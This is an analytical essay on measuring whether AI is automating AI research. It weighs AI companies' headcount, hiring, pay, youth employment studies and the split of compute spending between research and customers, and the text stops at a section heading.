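The same automation can raise or lower the number of researchers the company needs, depending on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 1.5, the company wants 2.45 times as much research and needs about 35% more researchers. With an elasticity of 0.5, it wants only 1.35 times as much research and needs about 26% fewer researchers.

Including the cost of compute can reverse the first result. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 reported in *全网吹爆Noam加盟，但OpenAI的亏损账单又厚了一页* (2026) that OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, including $10.6 billion to rent computing power from Microsoft. Staff therefore accounted for at most 45% of the cost. If staff made up the full 45%, and each piece of research still needed as much compute as before, the speedup in coding would make research only 20% cheaper. With an elasticity of 1.5, the company would then do 40%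 more research with 23% fewer researchers. Headcount would grow only if the elasticity were above about 2.6.

AI could also reduce the compute each experiment needs, which would make research cheaper again and favour hiring. Outsiders cannot easily tell which case applies, because research inside a company has no market price they could use to estimate demand.

### Headcount, openings and pay

Anthropic has published unusually detailed staff figures because it is preparing to go public. It had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That is five times its headcount at the end of 2024, according to *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

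Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 in 2023, while OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770. In November 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that its staff had grown from about 300 to 950 in less than a year. According to Contrary Research, the company had then deliberately slowed its hiring to maintain quality. Its staff has since grown about 2.5-fold a year on average, down from more than threefold. Anthropic chose to slow its hiring before there was firm evidence that AI sped up engineering, so the slowdown is weak evidence of automation.

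Outside estimates of headcount can be far off. *Anthropic*, an organisation chart by Palazzolo, put the company's headcount at around 3,000 in May 2026. Either Anthropic then added more than 2,000 people in under five months, or the estimate was already out of date. An error of that size would hide most of the changes that automation might cause.

These totals also include employees who don't do research, such as salespeople and lawyers. Whole-company figures are even less informative about Meta and Google DeepMind, whose AI researchers work inside much larger businesses. Meta has about 67,000 employees, so it could halve or double a research team of several hundred without changing the total much.

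Job adverts offer more detail, but their number is an unreliable measure of hiring. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, which tracks public job boards, found 749 openings across 33 teams at OpenAI on 21 August 2026. One advert, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been open for 3.2 years, and another, for an alignment researcher, had been open for two years. FirstIn suggests that such jobs have high standards or unattractive pay. Some may instead be standing adverts through which the company hires many people. The number of adverts is therefore not the number of vacancies, and it can stay the same while hiring speeds up or stops.

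The mix of junior and senior hires could be a more useful indicator, because AI seems likely to take over well-defined junior tasks first. But Amodei already described a focus on "senior hires from top companies" and fast-learning theoretical physicists in November 2024, so Anthropic's preference for experienced people is weak evidence of automation unless that preference has grown much stronger since. The forecasters who expected few inexperienced hires at large technology companies disagreed about whether AI was the reason, and the same doubt applies to hiring at AI companies.

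Pay is extremely high. Anthropic's personnel costs exceeded $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including about $1.1 billion in stock. That is $107,000 per worker per month, according to Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. OpenAI's British subsidiary averaged 110 staff in 2025, who cost about £2.3 million each, according to Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. Most of that was salaries and share awards.

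The O-ring model would predict this while people still do the bottleneck tasks. But larger share awards may also reflect investors' hopes for the company, regardless of whether people or AI do its research. Average pay can also hide the important change, since it might hardly move if research leaders' pay doubled while programmers' pay fell.

Gans argues in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* that workers who enjoy part of their job may spend unpaid time on it, and that their employer cannot easily stop them by paying for fewer hours. Many researchers probably fit this description, which is another reason the wage bill is an incomplete guide to how much human work remains.

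Ratios of cost to revenue are even less informative. Anthropic's personnel costs fell from more than twice its revenue in 2023 to 15% of it in the first nine months of 2026. Its revenue per employee reached $6.6 million, close to Nvidia's $7.2 million, as Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. Both figures would also have improved if customers had bought much more of what the company already sold.

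### Other reasons why headcount changes

Funding alone could explain most of Anthropic's growth. The company had raised more than $7 billion in total when it had 300 employees. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by October 2026 it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Total funding had grown about 20-fold and headcount about 18-fold. A company with that much money can hire almost anyone it wants, whether or not AI speeds up its research. If investors stopped funding it, it might dismiss researchers even if its AI could do none of their work.

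Competition for talent moves people between companies without changing how many the industry employs. In 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion licensing deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, the design behind most modern language models. In June 2026 he left for OpenAI, as Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*. Data from only one of the two companies would show a research team gaining or losing a leader, though automation caused neither change. The price of hiring him also depended heavily on what rivals might pay.

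As companies expand their products, they hire more people who do no research. OpenAI's prominent hires in 2026 included a chief marketing officer from ServiceNow, the head of Google Cloud's partner programmes and a researcher from Meta (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*). 钛媒体 reports that research jobs fell from 23% of OpenAI's hiring in 2021 to 4.4% in 2024, and quotes a former researcher on the company's shift from exploratory research to products.

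Most of this drop in the research share of hires came before AI could do much research, so automation is unlikely to explain most of it. The drop also doesn't imply that companies hired fewer researchers. A company that hired 23 researchers among 100 new staff in one year and 44 among 1,000 in another would show the same fall in share, while hiring nearly twice as many researchers.

Reorganisations can change a company's research headcount without anyone joining or leaving. If a company moves fifty engineers from a research team to a product team, the count falls by fifty, even though the engineers may go on improving the same models.

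### Whether continued hiring rules out the loop

The recent record of the leading companies shows that a company can have a feedback loop while still hiring researchers. Anthropic's staff grew fivefold in the 21 months before METR's October assessment of its progress. Even a speedup much smaller than METR estimated would mean that AI was accelerating research while the company was hiring quickly.

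OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gives a similar account of work there. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. People still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up systems. This is close to the O-ring picture, in which AI takes over some tasks and the others become more valuable. Two weeks before publication, OpenAI had hundreds of jobs open.

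OpenAI has a commercial interest in describing its tools as powerful, and it warned that overall progress would probably not grow as fast as the amount of code or the number of experiments. Even so, its account shows how both trends can continue together. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making "closing the loop" the core of its business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to rivals if it fails. Such a plan would give Anthropic a strong reason to hire people who can carry it out.

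Continued hiring is better evidence against near-full automation. A company whose AI could do all of a researcher's work at a competitive cost would have little reason to pay another researcher more than a million dollars a year. It might still hire for a while if it doubted the AI's reliability. The hiring figures also have to count researchers separately, since a company might automate its research and spend the savings on a larger sales team.

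Changes in research headcount are weak evidence about whether the loop in general is running, as an example with made-up but plausible numbers shows. Suppose a leading company's research staff has an 85% chance of growing in a given year if the loop is running and a 90% chance if it is not. Growth then has a likelihood ratio of 0.94, which lowers a 20% probability of the loop to 19%. If the staff does not grow, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises from 20% to 27%.

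### More informative workforce measures

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more precise version of the headcount measure. Companies would count AI researchers by seniority and by team, such as safety or pre-training (the first and largest stage of training a model). They would leave out business staff and people who build products on top of existing models, which would remove much of the distortion from product expansion. Personnel departments already hold most of the data, and outsiders can estimate some of it from sites such as LinkedIn.

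The team figures would also show whether the number of safety researchers is falling. If AI replaces researchers, fewer people may be left to check the AI's work, so such a fall could matter even if overall research continued at full speed.

Chan and colleagues also want to measure how much researchers' performance varies. If some people use AI much better than others, a widening performance gap could reveal AI's influence before headcount changes. Possible measures include completed goals, code contributions, salaries and compute budgets, though each has weaknesses. AI can increase the amount of code without improving the research, and a bidding war can widen the spread of salaries. Good research is also irregular, and long unproductive periods sometimes come before a breakthrough.

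The gap may not widen, either. In the O-ring model, a researcher who does each of ten tasks 10% better than a colleague produces about 2.6 times as much (1.1^10). If AI takes over eight of the tasks at the same quality for both, the better researcher produces only 1.21 times as much (1.1^2). Automation then makes researchers' output more equal, unless differences in how well they use AI outweigh this effect. Interpreting a change in either direction would therefore require an explanation from inside the company.

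Chan and colleagues accept that headcount may stay high or rise until AI can do the tasks that delay the others, such as setting research direction. They therefore recommend using headcount together with other measures.

A shrinking research staff would suggest automation if the company's compute for experiments and AI agents kept growing, because a company short of money would normally cut both. The case would be stronger if the cuts began in teams whose work AI does best, such as research engineering, soon after those teams received a better model. With automation, companies would also hire fewer juniors, while pay for the senior people who choose research directions would hold steady or rise. If several companies showed the same changes, a reorganisation or one manager's strategy would be a less likely cause, provided the researchers had not moved to a rival.

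This pattern would be strong evidence if it appeared, but its absence would mean little, because people may keep doing the bottleneck tasks until late in the process.

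## Employment in the wider economy

Too few people build AI to noticeably affect national employment statistics. The United States has about 32 million white-collar jobs, based on figures in Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so replacing them all with AI would cut white-collar employment by less than 0.02%. The statistics can only show AI's effect on everyone else's work, which depends mainly on how fast employers adopt existing AI. The feedback loop, by contrast, concerns how fast AI companies develop new AI.

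### Job losses without a loop, and a loop without job losses

Adoption could cut jobs even if AI never improved again. Suppose today's AI can do 30% of the work in some office job, and a tenth of employers use it to the full. If half of them do so four years later, and none has found extra work for people to do, employment in that job will have fallen by about 12%. The savings are large enough to make this plausible. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) finds that the businesses most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labour with about three cents of AI spending, although it warns that such substitution inside companies need not reduce total employment.

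A loop can also run while employment holds steady. An AI company might use a new model to find better training algorithms within weeks, while a hospital spends a year deciding whether the same model may see patient records. Something like this may already have happened. In October 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. A month later, American unemployment was only 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). METR's estimate is uncertain, but the unemployment rate would probably have been the same whether or not the estimate was right.

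### From a new model to a job statistic

A new AI ability takes a long time to affect employment figures. After a model's release, other companies run small trials and check the privacy, security and legal risks. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* notes that computers and the internet took decades to change workplaces fully. People can start using a chatbot immediately, but according to the article, the bigger risk to jobs will probably come from companies rebuilding whole workflows around AI, which takes much longer.

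A company that needs fewer people may stop replacing those who leave, so its headcount falls only as fast as staff leave. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, puts annual turnover at American contact centres at 30% to 45%. A centre that stopped hiring could lose a third of its staff in about a year without dismissing anyone. An office where 10% of people leave each year would take about four years to shrink as much.

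Research on employment also takes time. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the best-known study of its effect on young workers first appeared in August 2025. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) suggests that 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI to make an effect on graduates detectable. An AI company can release several generations of models during delays this long, so employment is a lagging indicator even of what AI can do.

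### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use data from ADP, a payroll company, to follow a fixed set of American employers that together employ 3.5 to 5 million workers. They sort occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks, and compare young workers in the more exposed occupations with those in the less exposed ones.

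Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (1 − 89 ÷ 110). The same measure showed a 15% shortfall in July 2025. The study's earlier headline figures, 13% and then 16%, are not comparable with the 19% because they came from a regression that adjusts for changes affecting a whole company.

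Experienced workers in the same occupations show no such gap. Total employment in the sample rose about 6%, and about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers in the most exposed occupations have become less likely to leave their jobs, by at least as much as their less exposed peers, whereas mass dismissals would have increased departures. The losses are also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find, using data on Anthropic's Claude, that youth employment fell about 10% further for each standard deviation increase in such use. They find no significant effect where people use AI to help with their work. This contrast is their best evidence that AI is a cause, though they describe all the results as correlations.

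### Why other studies find less

The gap nearly disappears in a large national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed in the ADP records, but about 2 points in the American Community Survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The ADP sample overrepresents large companies and exposed occupations. A summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revised survey weights.

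The Budget Lab at Yale looks at the whole labour market instead. Its researchers, writing for Brookings, tracked the mix of occupations for 33 months after ChatGPT's release and compared it with the periods after computers and the internet arrived. The mix changed slightly faster this time, but the acceleration began before ChatGPT's release. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

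Both sets of findings can be right. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. Losing 11% of those jobs removes at most 0.6% of all employment (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11), which is very hard to detect in the national mix of occupations. The Yale researchers acknowledge that their method would detect only large changes.

The occupational mix also does not show changes within jobs. An accountant who now spends the day checking AI's work is still counted as an accountant in the Yale data. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, find that workers highly exposed to AI have changed what they do in their jobs more than other workers have. Their chances of finding a job or moving to a new one have also fallen further.

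Studies of graduates disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Fairlie and Wu compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees, and found no significant relative rise in unemployment in the summer of 2026. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), from the US Census Bureau, found that among graduates from the most exposed subjects, initial employment fell 5 percentage points and earnings fell 13%, partly because some moved into lower-paying industries. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop still counts as employed, so the change would appear only in the earnings data.

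Studies disagree about whether AI is affecting jobs or pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a fall in employment among young workers but little change in base pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, by Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment company Apollo, covers 321 occupations and finds that real wage growth fell 6.7% where AI use was high, with no detectable effect on employment. Because it pools all ages, it could easily miss a fall in employment confined to the young. The ADP pay data used by Brynjolfsson and colleagues omit bonuses and overtime, where cuts may come first.

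### Call centres and software development

Call centres should be among the first places to lose jobs to existing AI, because chatbots do much the same work. Contact Center Pipeline cites official figures showing that the number of US customer service representatives has fallen about 4% since 2023, from 2,859,000 to 2,753,000.

Some of those American call centre jobs may have moved abroad. In late August, Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (2026) described overseas call centre employment as still soaring. Chatbots are another plausible cause of the American decline, but that would only be evidence that companies are adopting AI, since a chatbot can answer phones without contributing to AI research.

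Employment in software development is more relevant to a feedback loop, because programming is the part of AI research that AI does best. The first version of the ADP study, in August 2025, found that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. But in the 2026 version, excluding computer occupations leaves the wider employment gap essentially unchanged, and excluding technology companies makes it only slightly smaller.

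For a time after ChatGPT's release, pay rose somewhat faster for the youngest developers than for older ones, which would be odd if employers simply wanted fewer of them. Companies may have cut mostly their lowest-paid junior jobs, which would raise average pay among those who remained. Alternatively, fewer young people may have wanted the work. The *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), from the workforce data company Revelio Labs, records a decline in computer science enrolment since 2022, which could reduce the number of junior developers regardless of AI.

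### Rival explanations

Rising interest rates are an obvious alternative explanation, since they began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make it more expensive to hire now for growth later, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI was 17.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 17.8 after it. Their measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may understate the effect of rates on office work. However, the gap kept widening after rates stabilised and began to fall.

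Companies also hired too many people during the pandemic. Relative to the least exposed occupations, youth employment in the most exposed ones rose about 13 points above its 2018–19 level by mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed that rise. The other 17 came after late 2022 and took employment below its 2018–19 level, so a return to normal cannot explain them.

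This explanation is harder to rule out for the larger numbers in the news. Irwin and Brown report an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had followed its 2005–19 path. Anything that changed after 2019 could therefore contribute to the shortfall, and the researchers themselves mention interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring.

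Tax is a more specific explanation for the fall in software jobs. From 2022, American companies could no longer deduct the full cost of software development in the year they paid for it, which made developers more expensive to employ. This could explain part of the fall in junior software jobs, which seem the most relevant to AI research, but not a gap that persists when technology companies and computer occupations are excluded. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025, so the tax explanation becomes more likely if junior software hiring makes a lasting recovery and less likely if it stays weak.

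Work that people can do from home can often move abroad, but offshoring does not explain all of the ADP gap. The gap also appears in jobs that people cannot do remotely, including exposed occupations such as bank tellers and receptionists. Remote work may still matter. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job adverts and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. Fairlie and Wu also found some sign that graduate unemployment rose with the availability of remote work.

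Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap falls from 18 points to 9. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically significant. Something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates. Or AI may be best at what people learn in formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

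### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Some employers cite AI when they announce job cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs, counts announced cuts and records the reasons companies give. Companies attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November 2026, 28% of the month's total, according to the firm's figures in 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The count for the first eleven months was 142,393, up 160% on a year earlier. Total announced cuts fell 41% over the same period, as Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report*, but more than half of that drop came from government, so the drop is weak evidence about AI's effect either way.

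November's AI figure was over 16 times October's. AI's ability to replace people could not have grown that much in a month, so the jump must reflect when companies announced their plans. Procter & Gamble, for instance, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Such an announcement can come years before the job losses, and before the automation works.

Companies also have reasons to blame AI for layoffs that it did not mainly cause. A chief executive whose sales are falling may prefer to tell investors that the company is modernising. Another may cut staff to pay for AI, or in the hope of savings that AI has yet to deliver. Other employers probably keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. According to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger and the labour data company Lightcast advise employers to name the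 work that AI changes, which would let others check the claim. Even an accurate count of layoffs would miss the main effect in the ADP data, which is reduced hiring.

### How much a fall in junior hiring should change the odds

Suppose junior software hiring falls, and that this has a probability of 0.6 if the feedback loop is running and 0.5 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2. Someone who started with a 20% probability of a loop had odds of 0.25, which become

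0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30

and a probability of 0.30 ÷ 1.30, or about 23%. If hiring does not fall, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 and the probability drops to about 17%.

These inputs are guesses, but a much higher ratio would be hard to defend, because the loop affects most employers only through the tools they adopt. Say that AI coding tools cut junior hiring with probability 0.40 without a loop and 0.52 with one, since a loop would make the tools somewhat better. If the tools don't cut it, some other cause does so one time in six. The total probabilities are then

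without a loop: 0.40 + 0.60 ÷ 6 = 0.50

with a loop: 0.52 + 0.48 ÷ 6 = 0.60

Most of the dispute over young workers is about whether AI is to blame, but settling it would barely change the probability of a loop. Even if economists proved that AI tools were responsible and ruled out tax, interest rates and everything else, the ratio would be 0.52 ÷ 0.40 = 1.3, and the probability would rise only to about 25%.

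Collecting more studies of the same weakness doesn't help much either, because falls in payrolls, job adverts and graduate earnings could all follow from one decision by employers to hire fewer beginners. Treating them as three independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise the probability to 30%, which may be too high.

### The least uninformative series

Unemployment is among the worst measures for this purpose. It covers the whole workforce, and it leaves out people who take worse jobs or stop looking for work. Job adverts are quick to collect but increasingly unreliable. Revelio's tracker shows that adverts per hire rose 264% in a year, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that generative AI leads employers to advertise jobs they have less intention of filling.

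Monthly hiring rates by age and occupation are a better early indicator than headcount, because a company can stop hiring long before its headcount shrinks noticeably. Payroll records cover enough people to separate young developers from everyone else. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the ADP results on a public dashboard, where it suggests that particular groups of workers can be a leading indicator. Employment in these groups might change before employment in the wider economy, but it still lags behind AI progress.

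Researchers could learn more from the same records by linking them to particular models. They could list the tasks that a new model can do and its predecessor could not, then measure how soon hiring falls in jobs made up largely of those tasks. If each new model affected a wider range of jobs than the last, and did so sooner, AI's abilities would probably be growing faster, and the slow spread of old tools would not easily explain the pattern. That growth could still come from training on more chips rather than from a feedback loop, so researchers would also need figures on compute.

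## Spending on computing power and research

When AI takes over a researcher's task, part of the cost moves from payroll to computing power. A working feedback loop should therefore change how AI companies divide their money between the two, possibly before it changes how many people they employ. But these companies would be spending far more on compute even if AI did no research, so the split is more informative than the total.

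### How a loop would redirect money and chips

If a lab uses an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own, to write and debug experiments, it pays for the chips that run the agent instead of an engineer's time. It may also need many more chips for the experiments themselves. If agents prepare ten times as many experiments, running those experiments could cost far more than running the agents. Both costs push spending towards compute, although economists still disagree about how well compute can replace labour.

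The loop should also change how an AI company divides its chips among training models, running experiments, serving customers and running models for its own staff. Once a better model makes an hour of chip time worth more for internal research than for serving customers, the company gains by moving chips to research. It might also delay a training run if it could first use the same chips to find a better way to train.

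AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, projects that a leading company would by then use 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for generating training data, and only 5–10% for running the AI researchers. These numbers are guesses, but if they are roughly right, internal agents might use a small part of the chips even in a nearly automated lab. A rise in the agents' share from 0.5% to 5% could then matter more than a doubling of the total budget.

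### Two measures of the shift

Chan and colleagues propose two measures that would track these changes. The first is the capital share of AI research spending:

capital share = research compute costs ÷ all research costs × 100

"All research costs" means labour, compute and everything else the company spends on research. Capital's share of national income is a different measure, which covers the whole economy. Companies already record their research costs for budgets and taxes, and standard tax definitions of research would make these costs easier to compare.

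The second measure, the distribution of compute use, is how a company divides its computation among the stages of training, testing, experiments, internal use such as coding and research agents, and customers. Companies track their compute closely, but someone has to decide which category each job belongs in. Chan and colleagues suggest automatic classifiers for this.

A rise in the capital share is easy to misread because it can happen whether or not AI is taking over research. A company that spends $1 billion on researchers' salaries and $4 billion on compute has a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its compute spending to train larger models, the share rises to 89% (8 ÷ 9), although AI has taken over none of the research. The share also rises to 89% (4 ÷ 4.5) if AI running on the company's existing chips replaces half the researchers.

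Comparing internal use with customer use helps tell these cases apart. When a company grows, its staff and its customers both use more AI, so the ratio of internal to customer use may not change. The ratio rises if the company has AI do more of its research. The imaginary company in the table starts with $0.2 billion of its research compute running internal research agents, and spends another $2 billion on compute for customers. In the two automation cases, it triples the agents' compute by taking chips from training.

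| Change | Research salaries | Research compute | Capital share | Internal agents relative to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1bn | $4bn | 80% | 10% |
| Larger training runs | $1bn | $8bn | 89% | 10% |
| Everything doubles | $2bn | $8bn | 80% | 10% |
| AI replaces half the researchers | $0.5bn | $4bn | 89% | 30% |
| AI takes over tasks and researchers' pay rises by half | $1.5bn | $4bn | 73% | 30% |
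| Half the customers leave | $1bn | $4bn | 80% | 20% |

The capital share can even fall during automation if the remaining human work becomes more valuable and pay rises. The ratio of internal to customer use avoids this problem, but it gives a false alarm when customers leave, because it rises then too. Analysts would therefore need both amounts as well as the ratio. They would also need to exclude internal use by salespeople and accountants, which can grow without affecting research.

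Another weakness of the capital share is that it moves less as it approaches 100%. Replacing half the researchers raises it by nine points if it starts at 80%, but by only about two if it starts at 95%. Compute spending per dollar of salary doubles in both cases, so it would be a better number to publish.

### What company accounts reveal

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Revenue grew much faster, from $1.163 billion to $16.286 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that the company spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. On the same figures, quarterly compute spending rose about sixfold, from $0.9 billion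 to $5.5 billion, so the ratio mostly reflects how well the product sells.

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the company's first-half compute bill went to research and development and that an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. For 2025, Epoch AI put Anthropic's research compute at $4.1 billion and its compute for customers at $2.7 billion, which would make the customer share about 40%. That share therefore seems to have shrunk while sales boomed, as one would expect if Anthropic were moving compute into research.

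This is weak evidence. Epoch AI worked from press reports of Anthropic's projections and inferred the cost of serving customers from the company's profit margin, so the two figures may not cover the same things. Anthropic may also have found cheaper ways to serve customers. Research compute includes training runs and experiments designed by people, so a larger research budget doesn't necessarily mean that AI is doing more research.

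Outsiders can estimate the capital share only roughly. Epoch AI's figures imply that Anthropic's costs totaled $9.7 billion in 2025. If all costs other than compute were for research, the capital share would have been 59%, but the true figure was probably higher. OpenAI's reported payments to Microsoft for compute suggest that its share was at least 55% that year.

If two-thirds of Anthropic's compute bill went to research in the first half of 2026, research compute came to about $6 billion. Personnel costs were roughly $3.3 billion, judging by the company's nine-month and third-quarter figures. Excluding other research costs, such as purchased data, compute made up about 65% of research spending if every employee did research and 78% if researchers received half the pay. This 13-point uncertainty is larger than the nine-point rise from replacing half the researchers in the example, so the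 apparent increase since 2025 can't be taken as evidence of automation.

Epoch AI has also broken down OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. OpenAI owned few chips then, so its cloud bill covered almost all its compute. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025 cost about $500 million, out of roughly $5 billion for all research compute. The rest went to trial runs at different scales, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and other research. It would include any spending on agents doing research, but the breakdown does not list that separately.

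OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, probably because OpenAI was under pressure to release a model quickly. Larger final runs therefore do not seem to explain the increase in spending, but human researchers could have used the extra compute for their own experiments.

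The 100-fold rise that OpenAI reported in July 2026 is much closer to the measure Chan and colleagues want. It was a rise in the share of research compute that runs AI for internal coding, so growth in the overall research budget cannot explain it. The starting share would be as useful to know as the growth. It must have been 1% or less, since a share cannot exceed 100%. A rise from 0.1% to 10% would be a big change in how OpenAI does research, while a rise from 0.001% to 0.1% would hardly matter.

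### Customers, expectations or the loop

Customer demand can raise compute spending quickly. Between August and December 2025, OpenAI spent about $4 billion on compute to run its models and took in $6 billion of revenue, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, each extra billion dollars of sales adds about $670 million to compute spending, even with no change in research.

Costs could also outgrow sales without any shift towards research, partly because of prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the filing of 2 November that Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.5 billion in the third. That is a 65% increase, while revenue grew 47%. But the third-quarter expenses included $5.0 billion for compute on short-term contracts, which costs Anthropic much more than its long-term compute,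 and $2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off revenue growth.

Long-term contracts mostly reflect expectations. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic has commitments of $895.4 billion over the next two decades, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The part owed to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between two filings a week apart. AI's usefulness to Anthropic's researchers is very unlikely to have changed that much in a week.

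In the November filing, Anthropic also told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A company that believes this has good reason to reserve chips before its rivals do, and it would sign the same contracts even if the acceleration never came. The contracts also don't guarantee that customers will want the chips. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its own obligations remain.

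If the loop is causing spending, that spending should come after AI has become more useful for research. The clearest case would be a company that gets a better model and, within weeks, moves chips it already has to internal research agents. New data centres take too long to build to explain such a quick change. The evidence would be stronger if customers were waiting for capacity at the time, because the company would be giving up revenue for research.

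Paying a premium for short-term compute could be similar evidence, because a company that does so must have an immediate use for the chips. A contract for 2030 may only reflect hope of future demand. If much of Anthropic's $5.0 billion went to running research agents, that would suggest the company finds them very valuable, but if it went to serving customers, it would only be evidence of strong sales.

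### Chips and data centres

Worldwide figures are less useful for detecting the loop because most AI compute is outside the companies where the loop would start. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. Google and Meta together owned about a third, but much of that served Google's cloud customers or ran other systems, such as those that recommend videos and posts.

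The total is also growing so fast that it would hide a large change in research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. If the five developers had 45% of the world's compute and used 5% of their share to run research agents, doubling that use would raise world demand by about 2%, which is less than ten days' growth at the current pace.

Growth in chip sales has not sped up either. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This slowdown is weak evidence against the loop, because factory capacity can limit sales even when AI companies want to buy more. But it makes a sudden increase in new chips a less likely explanation for any recent acceleration in AI progress.

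Capacity to run AI agents has grown 4.6-fold in a year, faster than compute capacity, so each unit of compute can support about 1.8 times as much agent work as before. A company could therefore get much more research from its agents without giving them a larger share of its compute. But the growth in agent capacity is an estimate of what the chips could do, and customers' agents may take up most of the new capacity.

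Technology companies' investment in data centres is the spending furthest removed from research. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies that invest more than their businesses bring in must draw on savings or raise money, so they are betting on future demand. They may expect AI to accelerate research, or only to rent out many servers. A fall in this investment would also be ambiguous, because higher borrowing costs could cause it.

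### Whether better algorithms raise compute spending

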